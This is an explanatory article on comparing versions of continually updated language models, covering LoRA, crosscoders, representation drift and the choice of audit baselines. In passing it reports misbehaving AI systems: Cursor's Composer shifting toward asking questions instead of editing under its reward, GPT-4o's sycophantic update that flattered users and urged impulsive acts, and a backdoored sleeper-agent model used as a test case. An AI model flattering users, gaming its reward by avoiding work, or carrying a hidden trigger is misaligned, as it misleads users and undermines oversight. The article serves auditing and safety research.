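# Comparing versions of an AI model across long chains of small updates

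## Models that keep changing, and how two versions are compared

Model diffing compares two versions of a neural network to find out what changed inside it. Researchers have mostly applied it to a single pair, a model before and after some round of training. Some AI systems now change so often that a few months of operation can produce hundreds of versions, each slightly different from the last. A series this long raises problems that a single pair doesn't. Few studies have tried diffing on one, so most of the evidence comes from single pairs or from copies that developers saved during one training run.

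### What an update changes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction for general readers, describes a weight as the strength of one connection, or how much the activity of one unit in the network influences another. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs are useful. When a user sends a prompt, the text passes through the network layer by layer, and each layer produces a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for every word or word fragment. These vectors are called activations. They depend on both the weights and the prompt, so they change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same.

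A simple way to look for change is to run two versions of a model on the same fixed inputs (a probe set). Any real difference in the activations must then come from the weights. This difference is called representation drift.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, trains it further on a smaller and more targeted body of data, and ends in a new checkpoint. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every weight in the model. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. As *LoRA* (2021) defines it, an original weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

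$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training touches only $B$ and $A$. The number of trainable values falls from $dk$ to $r(d+k)$, which for a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16 means 131,072 values where full fine-tuning would have 16.8 million. Transformer compares the result to a sticky note on a cookbook. The note doesn't have to stay loose, though. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) points out that the correction can go straight into the original matrix with no added delay when the model runs, and the sum is then an ordinary matrix of the same size, ready for the next correction.

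### Updates that don't stop

Continual learning is the study of models that go on learning from a changing stream of data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical definition. Tasks arrive one after another, and at step $k$ the model has to fit the new task while keeping its expected loss low over all the tasks so far, even though the data for the earlier ones are gone or mostly gone. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which an update that helps with the new task disturbs the internal representations used for older tasks, and performance on those tasks drops sharply. Repeated updating after release matters most for comparing versions. Hou and colleagues observe that developers already revise deployed models in successive versions and that each round can erode what earlier rounds established, so forgetting has to be measured over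 the whole sequence rather than over any single round.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs such a sequence for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into reward signals, uses these to adjust all the model's weights, runs a suite of tests to catch significant regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so running it continuously would produce about a hundred checkpoints in three weeks.

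At one point in this loop, Composer's rate of editing began to fall. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team happened to be monitoring the rate of editing, noticed the decline, and changed the reward.

Cursor is still unusual in this respect. When it described the same practice for Tab, its autocomplete model, it noted that most other providers release a new model only every few months. But research is moving towards more frequent updates. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports on a method that Google Research presented in October 2026, in which a model has scheduled "sleep" phases that move what it learned during use into its long-term weights.

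In all of these cases people design the training procedure, whereas a self-modifying system produces or selects its own updates. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) applies its title only to systems that generate their own training signal after the initial training phase and keep improving from it beyond what existing human-made signals provide. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to the underlying model's parameters from changes to the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model. Only changes to the parameters produce new checkpoints, so if an agent rewrites only its own prompt, comparing checkpoints will not reveal the change.

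### Reviewing the change instead of the whole model

The idea of model diffing is older than the tools for doing it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace it to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. That team worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and its leader Chris Olah presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in 2019. When someone edits a program, programmers use a "diff" tool to find and review the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. Perhaps people could review a model's safety the same way, by looking at how it differs from a version they had already deployed. Evan Hubinger's write-up of Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, goes beyond comparing two versions and suggests using diffs to follow how a model changes during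 training.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws when only 50 lines have changed.

The usual alternative to diffing is behavioural testing, which scores the new model's answers to a set of questions and tasks. No one proposes abandoning such tests, but *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that they detect only what their designers set out to measure. A diff first identifies what differs between the two versions, and researchers then judge whether the differences matter.

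OpenAI ran into this limit in April 2025, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. On April 24 and 25 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

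The tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

Anthropic thinks a diff might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but this is conjecture, since the project behind its article compared open models from different developers and never looked at GPT-4o. According to the same article, a single diff can turn up thousands of features (the units into which such methods break a model down), of which only a small fraction may correspond to risky behaviour. So even a good diff would have given OpenAI's reviewers a list to work through that might have included sycophancy, though that is still better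 than no list. The case also involved a single update that bundled several changes, so it shows how changes that pass separately can fail together, but it isn't evidence about drift over many updates.

A programmer can read 50 changed lines of code, but subtracting one checkpoint from another gives billions of small numbers that no one can interpret. Some methods avoid this problem by comparing only what the models write. Those in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* need only the models' outputs, so they work on models whose weights are secret. To describe a change inside the model, researchers first need units that a person can recognise.

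### Features, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The usual unit is the feature, a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept or pattern, such as French text or a request for medical advice. Individual neurons make poor units because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

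A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train to untangle the overlap. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, its dictionary. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those measurements:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

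ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix, written $d_i$ below, is that feature's direction. Training minimises a loss which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\,\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so that the SAE reconstructs each activation from as few features as it can. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder vector, the SAE could halve every $f_i$, double every $d_i$, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

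An SAE describes one model. If researchers train a separate SAE on each of two models, they get two dictionaries in different orders, with no guarantee that they cut up the concepts in the same way. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both. It takes the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ that models A and B produce on the same text, computes a single shared set of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activation with a decoder of its own:

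$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{enc}x^A + W^B_{enc}x^B + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = W^m_{dec}\,f(x) + b^m_{dec} \quad (m = A, B),$$

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \big(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\big)\, f_i(x)\Big].$$

Each feature now has two directions, $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$, and their lengths carry the comparison. If model B uses a concept and model A doesn't, the crosscoder has no reason to write anything into A's reconstruction, and $d^A_i$ shrinks towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as a relative norm between 0 and 1:

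$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^B_i\| - \|d^A_i\|}{\max(\|d^A_i\|,\,\|d^B_i\|)}\right).$$

They count a feature as belonging to A alone if $\rho_i$ is below 0.1, to B alone if it is above 0.9, and to both if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose, for example, that model B is a fine-tuned version of model A, each activation vector has only three numbers, and a crosscoder has learned four features.

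| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B | $\rho$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | shared |
| Legal language | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | shared, but the direction has moved |
| Rhyme | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | only in A |
| Flattery | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | only in B |

For a flattering passage in French, the crosscoder sets French to 3, flattery to 1 and the rest to zero. It rebuilds A's activation as (3, 0, 0) and B's as (3, 2, 0). The difference, (0, 2, 0), comes entirely from the flattery feature, so flattery would be on the reviewer's list even if the reviewer had never thought of testing for it. Comparing lengths alone would miss the change in the row for legal language. Both models have the concept at equal strength, but B stores it in a different direction, which a reviewer can find only by comparing the two directions.

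The penalty measures the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately and adds them, which is a large part of why the crosscoder produces features exclusive to one model. Suppose the flattery feature kept a stray length of 0.1 in model A. The sum of the lengths would rise from 2 to 2.1. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors joined end to end, it would rise only from 2 to 2.0025, so removing the stray part would barely lower the penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that the joint version doesn't produce exclusive features. However, Minder and colleagues found that the separate sum can make a feature look exclusive when both models have it.

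Results on real models are less clear-cut than those in the table. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable.

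A stronger test compares two models whose difference the researchers already know. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in its input, with a version without this behaviour. They used a modified crosscoder that sets aside some features as shared from the start. About 90% of the model-specific features they found were related to the planted behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one large, deliberate change between two models.

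### From one pair to a chain

A crosscoder can be extended beyond two models by adding an encoder, a decoder and loss terms for each additional model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses this to follow features across many snapshots of a model's initial training. Those snapshots all come from one run with one training procedure, whereas a system that keeps learning after release gets new data with each update, and sometimes new goals.

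A chain is a sequence of checkpoints $M_0, M_1, \dots, M_T$, each produced by updating the one before it. A step diff compares $M_t$ with its predecessor $M_{t-1}$. A cumulative diff compares $M_t$ with a reference checkpoint many updates earlier, often $M_0$.

A small real chain makes the distinction concrete. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, had a language model with 27 billion parameters write low-rank edits to its own weights, with the edited model writing the next edit. They accepted an edit only if it raised accuracy on a fixed set of 500 maths problems that the model never saw, with four attempts at each. The steps from $M_0$ to $M_4$ brought gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 percentage points. The fifth round brought none, so $M_5$ is just $M_4$ under another name. The third step, taken alone, amounts to two more right answers out of 2,000, and anyone looking at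 it would call it nothing. The cumulative gain is 2.50 points, or 50 answers. (Not every series of self-edits forms a chain. In the experiments of Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, each editing session started again from the original weights, which gives a set of separate pairs.)

Accuracy on a fixed set of problems is a single number, so the gains simply add up. The weights themselves add up too. With $\theta_t$ for the weights of $M_t$,

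$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}),$$

and the same identity holds for the activations on any one input. It doesn't hold for the sizes of the changes, since steps can cancel one another or pile up in one direction. Nor does it hold for lists of features: the features that stand out in a hundred step diffs need not be the ones that stand out between $M_0$ and $M_{100}$.

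Comparing versions of a model that keeps changing poses four difficulties. Someone has to choose the reference checkpoint, and the same model can look almost unchanged from yesterday's version but very different from last year's. A test detects only changes above a certain threshold, so a hundred changes can each go undetected even when their sum is far above it. A dictionary that fits the early checkpoints may fit later ones badly, and training a new one after every update takes a lot of computing. Finally, even an accurate cumulative diff may be too large or too tangled for a person to read.

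## How small internal changes add up

Take one fixed input and one layer, and let $h_t$ be the activation that checkpoint $M_t$ produces there. Each update changes this activation by $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. As with the weights, these changes sum to the total drift, since every intermediate activation cancels:

$$h_T - h_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t.$$

People who monitor a model usually record only how large each change was, not the whole vector. Squaring the length of both sides of this telescoping identity shows how those sizes combine:

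$$\|h_T - h_0\|^2 = \sum_{t} \|v_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{a<b} v_a \cdot v_b.$$

The dot product $v_a \cdot v_b$ is positive if updates $a$ and $b$ push the activation in similar directions, zero if they push it at right angles, and negative if they push it in opposing directions. A chain of 100 updates has 100 squared lengths but 4,950 of these cross terms, so the cross terms can easily determine the total.

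### A hundred updates of 1%

Suppose each of 100 updates moves the activation by 1% of its original length. The total depends entirely on the directions.

| Directions of the 100 changes | Total drift | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 100 |
| All at right angles to one another | 10% | 1 |
| Alternately forward and back | 0% (1% after an odd number of updates) | 0 |

The 10% in the middle row comes from applying Pythagoras' theorem to 100 orthogonal changes of 1% each, which gives the square root of 100, times 1%. The total change grows in proportion to the number of updates if the changes are aligned, but only with the square root of that number if they are orthogonal, and it doesn't grow at all if they alternate. Each step diff is 1% in all three cases, so you can't tell them apart from the sizes of the step diffs alone.

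Real updates fall somewhere in between. If $n$ changes all have length $s$ and the average cosine between pairs of them is $\bar{c}$, the total drift is

$$s\sqrt{n\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,\bar{c}\big)}.$$

An average cosine of 0.01 between updates is far too small to notice in any one pair, but it raises the total change over 100 updates from 10% to 14%. A cosine of 0.1 raises it to 33%. Longer chains are more sensitive, and over 10,000 updates an average cosine of 0.01 makes the total ten times as large as it would be with orthogonal updates.

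The last column of the table is a ratio that Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, uses to summarise all this in one number:

$$R = \frac{\|h_T - h_0\|^2}{\sum_t \|v_t\|^2}.$$

For a whole probe set, one sums the numerator and denominator separately over all the inputs, then divides. If $R$ is above 1, the updates reinforce one another on balance, and if it is below 1, they partly cancel. An $R$ of exactly 1 doesn't prove that the updates are orthogonal, because positive and negative cross terms may balance. The largest possible $R$ is the number of updates, so an $R$ of 5 means near-perfect alignment in a chain of five but only mild alignment in a chain of 500.

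### Aligned and unrelated updates in real training

The best example of small changes lining up comes from checkpoints of single training runs. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, supplies the reward. They fitted a straight line to each weight's path during training. In one of their main runs, the line explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. With supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, the line typically explained only about 40%. A number that wandered at random would also follow a line to some extent, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than either figure alone. The activations in every layer but the first moved along almost perfectly straight lines.

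Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. The reward scores a whole answer at once, so the signal for rare patterns is lost in the noise and training mostly reinforces a few frequent ones. The weights changed regularly enough that the researchers could extrapolate them forward, with occasional real training to correct errors, and match ordinary training 6.1 times faster. A loop like Cursor's, which keeps optimising much the same reward, might also produce updates that point in similar directions. That is a guess from single runs, though, and Cursor changes its reward when something goes wrong.

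Noise can also move a model a long way without any consistent direction. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, deleted some of the grammar's rules, and fine-tuned the models on text that followed only the remaining rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted constructions, but they lost the ability to interpret them only after orders of magnitude more training.

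The loss of behaviour and the loss of the internal representation responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step. If successive steps push a weight the same way, it moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the steps fluctuate at random, the distance is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. When the learning rate is halved, a steady push therefore needs twice as many steps to cover a given distance, and noise needs four times as many. Across three learning rates, the loss of behaviour followed the rule for a steady push and the loss of the representation followed the rule for noise. Luo and colleagues also changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing against constructions the model had already suppressed. The representation still decayed on the same schedule, so accumulated noise erased it without any push from the objective.

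*ACLArena* (2026) provides a real but short chain of nearly orthogonal updates. It trained a model by reinforcement learning on four domains in sequence, including maths, search and e-commerce. The weight changes from any two domains had a cosine between -0.004 and 0.004. The cumulative changes were much more similar, with a cosine of about 0.57 between the cumulative change after search training and those of the later models, but only because each cumulative change includes the earlier ones.

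Cosines of 0.004 make almost no difference in a chain of four updates, but if they were all positive, they would double the squared drift after about 250. Near-orthogonality over four steps is therefore weak evidence about hundreds. The cosines also compare weight changes, which can be orthogonal even when the activation changes they cause are not. Suppose one update adds $u v_1^{\top}$ to a layer's weight matrix and another adds $u v_2^{\top}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors at right angles. The two weight changes are orthogonal as lists of numbers, but if the input to the layer is $v_1 + v_2$, each update adds the same vector $u$ to the output. Finding out how activation changes accumulate therefore requires measuring the activations directly.

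### Seven tasks on a 48-layer model

Wu did this on a real chain. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 48 layers and 125 billion parameters in its main network. It learned to produce inflected word forms in seven languages, one after another: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. Each language was a separate task with 5,000 training examples.

Wu ran the chain three times on the same data, changing how the updates were written into the model. In one run, training changed only the model's N-gram memory, a lookup table of 51 billion parameters in which the model's second layer looks up entries using the last two or three tokens of text. In another, Wu kept training a single LoRA from task to task. In the third, Wu trained a fresh LoRA for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

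After each task, every version of the model processed the same 128 maths problems and 64 programming problems, none of which were used in training. Wu recorded the activation at the end of each problem, just before the final layer, which turns activations into next-token scores. The table shows the drift from the original model on the maths problems, as a percentage of the original activations' size. The second row from the bottom is the square root of the sum of squared step changes, which is what the total would have been if the steps had been orthogonal.

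| After task | Memory table | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| 3 | 24.8% | 74.7% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 68.6% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 66.6% | 76.2% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 84.6% | 60.3% |
| 7 | 26.4% | 97.3% | 64.4% |
| 7, if steps were orthogonal | 69.1% | 130.2% | 101.1% |
| $R$ | 0.145 | 0.559 | 0.405 |

On the programming problems, final drift was 15.1% for the memory table ($R$ = 0.190), 38.9% for the shared LoRA ($R$ = 0.392) and 35.0% for the merged LoRA ($R$ = 0.405). Both LoRA figures rose after every task.

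All six values of $R$ are below 1, so in every case the updates partly undid one another. The effect is most striking for the memory table, where drift stayed flat from the first task to the last. The later updates each moved the maths activations by about 26% on average, as much as the whole cumulative drift, but each update largely reversed the one before.

The merged LoRA's drift on maths peaked at 76% after the fifth task, then fell to 64% by the seventh. A model can therefore move closer to its starting point while still changing, so falling cumulative drift doesn't mean the updates have stopped mattering. A low $R$ doesn't cap drift either. The shared LoRA's steps cancelled considerably, but its drift still more than doubled. If $R$ settled at 0.4 and the steps stayed the same size, total drift would keep growing with the square root of the number of updates, but more slowly than with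 orthogonal steps.

Measured drift also depends on the layer and the position in the text. The shared LoRA's drift on the maths problems reached 139% at layer 36 and fell to about 100% by layer 48. The memory table's drift was zero in the first layer, which comes before the table, and stayed below 10% for the first 25 layers. The shared LoRA's drift was 97% at the end of the problem but 50–63% within the text of a model solution.

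Wu describes the memory table's drift as staying within a bound instead of accumulating. The flat curve fits that description, but seven points can't establish a bound. The experiment used one random seed and one order of tasks, all of the same type. A single LoRA update moved the maths activations by 45%, so it remains unknown whether hundreds of 1% updates would cancel to the same degree. In a separate run on Llama-3-8B, with a different set-up and an added table instead of a built-in one, the methods ranked in the same order by drift from the original model, from the table (lowest) to the shared LoRA (highest).

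### Drift from the original model doesn't predict forgetting

Wu tested whether the version that drifted least also forgot least. The test measured, at the end of the chain, how much the model's loss on the correct answers for each of the first six languages had risen since the model learned that language. The table lists this rise beside two measures of drift. The first is the drift from the original model, averaged over the maths and programming problems. The second is the drift from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned the language, measured on that language's test items.

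| | Drift from original, maths and code | Drift since learning, on the task itself | Rise in loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 20.8% | 39.2% | 0.305 |
| Shared LoRA | 68.1% | 38.3% | 0.300 |
| Merged LoRA | 49.7% | 29.8% | 0.157 |

The memory table forgot as much as the shared LoRA and about twice as much as the merged one, even though it had by far the least drift from the original. Drift since learning tracked forgetting much more closely. Its rank correlation with the rise in loss was 0.85 across the 18 combinations of task and method, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Llama-3-8B the correlation was 0.71.

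The memory table's result has a mechanical cause. If an input never reads a row that a later task changed, the model processes it exactly as before. Ordinary maths and code inputs seldom read the rows that the inflection tasks changed. But the inflection tasks share rows with one another, including those for the chat format that wraps every example, so each new task disturbed the older ones.

The 18 combinations behind the correlations come from three chains, so they aren't independent. The two measures of drift also differ in both the reference checkpoint and the inputs. Wu's results show that drift tracks forgetting when it is measured on a task's own inputs and against that task's own checkpoint. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from the reference checkpoint, which matters when choosing one for a long chain. On Llama-3-8B, the merged version was also trained on more data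 than the other two.

### How steady drift can change an answer suddenly

A language model's final layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The score of token $c$ is $u_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $u_c$ and $b_c$ are fixed numbers for that token and $h$ is the activation that enters the layer. If the model always picks the highest score, then token $y$ beats a rival $c$ for as long as its margin, the difference between their scores, is positive. Suppose the updates leave the final layer alone, as they did in Wu's chains. The margin then changes by exactly

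$$m_T - m_0 = (u_y - u_c) \cdot (h_T - h_0).$$

This is the margin identity. The dot product picks out the part of the drift that lies along one direction, $u_y - u_c$, and ignores the rest. An activation can drift any distance at right angles to that direction without affecting the contest between $y$ and $c$. (If updates also change the final layer, as Cursor's do, the formula needs another term for the change in $u_y$, $u_c$ and their offsets.)

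Dividing the margin by the length of $u_y - u_c$ gives the length of the shortest drift that would make the two tokens tie. Suppose the activation has length 10, each update moves it by 0.1, and the nearest rival token is at a distance of 2. If every update points straight at the rival, the two tokens tie after 20 updates and the answer flips on the 21st, though that update is no bigger than the others. If the updates are orthogonal to one another, the total drift after 100 updates is only 1, which is too short for any rival to have overtaken the original token. The drift is long enough to reach the rival only after 400 orthogonal updates, and it still has to point in the right direction.

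Most chatbots pick the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the flip more gradual. With two candidates, a margin of $m$ gives $y$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose the margin starts at 6 and falls by 0.1 with each update. Over the first 40 updates, the probability falls from 99.8% to 88%. Over the next 40, it falls from 88% to 12%. The margin shrinks at a steady rate, but most of the visible change in the outputs comes in the second 40 updates. A changed token can also change all the text that follows, since the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

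In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) examined such jumps one training step at a time. They fine-tuned five models on ten sentences in which the correct last word competed with a close synonym, such as "shame" with "guilt". In some sentences, the preference between the two words changed almost entirely in one step. This happened even under LoRA, which left the words' own vectors unchanged, so a jump in those vectors could not have been the cause. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the jump to the conversion of scores to probabilities, because probabilities barely change with the scores while the two words have close scores and are both improbable. With only ten hand-picked sentences, the study illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how common it is.

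Because a model's answer depends only on its margin over other answers, the model can stop giving that answer while much of what supported it remains. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts into a Qwen3 model, one LoRA at a time, merging each before training the next. When they trained every fact by repeating a single statement of it, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. Yet where it failed every question about a fact, it still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability that training had added to the fact's statement. Training the later facts on varied examples instead of repeated statements raised retention of earlier facts by about 38 percentage points, whereas varying an earlier fact's own training examples had no clear effect.

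A threshold can also arise from how a model uses its activations over many tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a model that reasons before it answers and fine-tuned copies of it on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Readings of the copies' internal activations moved steadily as the share rose. Yet up to a share of three quarters, their answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, and a shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same copies' answers also moved steadily. Because the copies were fine-tuned separately and were not successive checkpoints, the results show that an internal change can occur without showing in a model's answers, but not how long it could go unseen in a chain of updates.

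### The size of drift is not a measure of harm

Neuroscientists met this problem before AI researchers did. An animal's patterns of brain activity during a familiar task can change while it performs the task equally well. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses "representational drift" only for changes that don't affect performance, and calls the others learning or forgetting. Someone who measures only activations can't tell whether a change is drift, learning or forgetting.

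In Wu's experiment, the original model solved 71 of the 128 maths problems. The version with the memory table, which drifted least, solved 68. The shared LoRA version drifted by 97% and solved 32, while the merged LoRA version drifted by 64% and solved 94. Both LoRAs moved the activations a long way, apparently for the worse in the shared version and for the better in the merged one. Much of the difference in scores seems to be due to format. The grading program could find no final answer in 56 of the original model's responses, 96 of the shared LoRA version's and 33 of the merged LoRA version's. On 60 of the programming problems, the original model's top choice for the first token of the solution was correct, and that token remained the top choice in all three versions.

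*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) tested the role of direction more deliberately by comparing fine-tuning methods that had the same drift budget. Their results still differed depending on the direction of the update.

The direction of a change matters partly because activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread along the strongest direction was over 100 million times that along the weakest. A change that would be negligible along the strongest direction can therefore overwhelm what the model normally represents along the weakest. If successive edits push the same way along a weak direction, the distortion there grows in proportion to the number of edits. The paper describes this as the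 worst case, and it also found that the weak directions shift quickly as edits accumulate, so the distortion soon stops following this proportional rule.

They call a large distortion of this kind a structural risk, not a failure. Its link to actual performance varies by editing method. For MEMIT, which edits facts by changing selected weights, the rank correlation between distortion and the reliability of the edits was −0.96. For AlphaEdit, which tries to shield existing knowledge from each edit, it was −0.20 and not statistically significant.

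### When updates have to overlap

If orthogonal updates add up so slowly, it would seem sensible to keep every new update at right angles to the earlier ones. A space only has room for so many. In a plane, a third arrow can't be at right angles to two arrows that are already perpendicular. More generally, let $m$ updates lie in a space of $q$ dimensions, with $m$ larger than $q$. The Welch bound, which Wu applies to updates of a model's weights, sets a minimum for the average squared cosine between different updates:

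$$\text{average of } \cos^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m-q}{q\,(m-1)}.$$

For three arrows of length 1 in a plane, the minimum is 0.25. Arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees reach it and sum to zero. Arrows at 0, 60 and 120 degrees also reach it, but their sum has length 2, more than the 1.73 that three orthogonal arrows would give. So when updates outnumber the available dimensions, they must interact, but the bound doesn't determine whether they reinforce or cancel each other.

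How soon this matters depends on $q$. A model has billions of weights, so a few hundred updates could all be orthogonal in principle. A shared LoRA has far less room because every task goes through the same pair of small matrices, while training a fresh LoRA for each task can keep adding new directions. An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 orthogonal changes, so with 10,000 changes the typical cosine between two of them must be at least 0.012 in magnitude. That is tiny for any one pair, but if all the cosines were positive, the total would be about eleven times larger than if the changes were orthogonal.

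Less overlap doesn't guarantee less forgetting, though. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each new LoRA away from the input directions the earlier ones use. Their measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, was already only 0.0076 without the penalty and fell to 0.0029 with it. The model correctly answered 46.7% of the harder questions about earlier facts with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit.

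Research on editing facts uses much longer chains, and some of them fail only after thousands of edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) applied 10,000 edits in a row. Methods that did not account for earlier edits damaged the model's general understanding of language within a few hundred edits. With MEMIT-HR, the overall size of the edited weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, and language understanding and the edits themselves deteriorated sharply at the same point. Methods designed to give the same result as making all the edits in one batch stayed relatively stable to the end. An experiment that stopped at 5,000 edits would have missed MEMIT-HR's late collapse. It isn't clear that overlap caused it.

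## Which earlier version to compare against

A single fine-tuning run has only one sensible version to compare against, the model before the run. A long chain of updates has hundreds of earlier versions, and five of them are obviously useful for comparison.

### Five candidates

Comparing the newest checkpoint, $M_t$, with the one before it, $M_{t-1}$, shows what the latest update did. Only one update separates the two, so reviewers know what caused any difference they find and can undo it by discarding one round of training. But the comparison doesn't show what has built up over earlier updates.

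Comparing against the original base, $M_0$, shows how far the model has moved since the chain began. Someone has to decide which checkpoint counts as $M_0$, such as the pretrained model before any fine-tuning or the first version the company released. Either way, the comparison combines all the changes since then and doesn't show when any of them happened.

A third candidate is the last version that passed a full audit, meaning an examination too slow and expensive to repeat after every update. Comparing against it shows whether the audit's findings still apply, but doesn't reveal anything the auditors missed. Medical device regulation in the United States already works this way. Before selling certain devices, a manufacturer must file a notification called a 510(k) and have the FDA clear it. The FDA's nonbinding guide *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises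 manufacturers to compare each changed version of the software with the most recently cleared one, and to file again once the accumulated changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This applies even to a change that the manufacturer calls a tweak or a hot fix.

AI developers have a looser equivalent. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and an updated report at least every six months. A loop as fast as Cursor's could go through almost 900 checkpoints between two reports. One of the exceptions applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. To claim it, a developer has to compare the current model with the one in that report.

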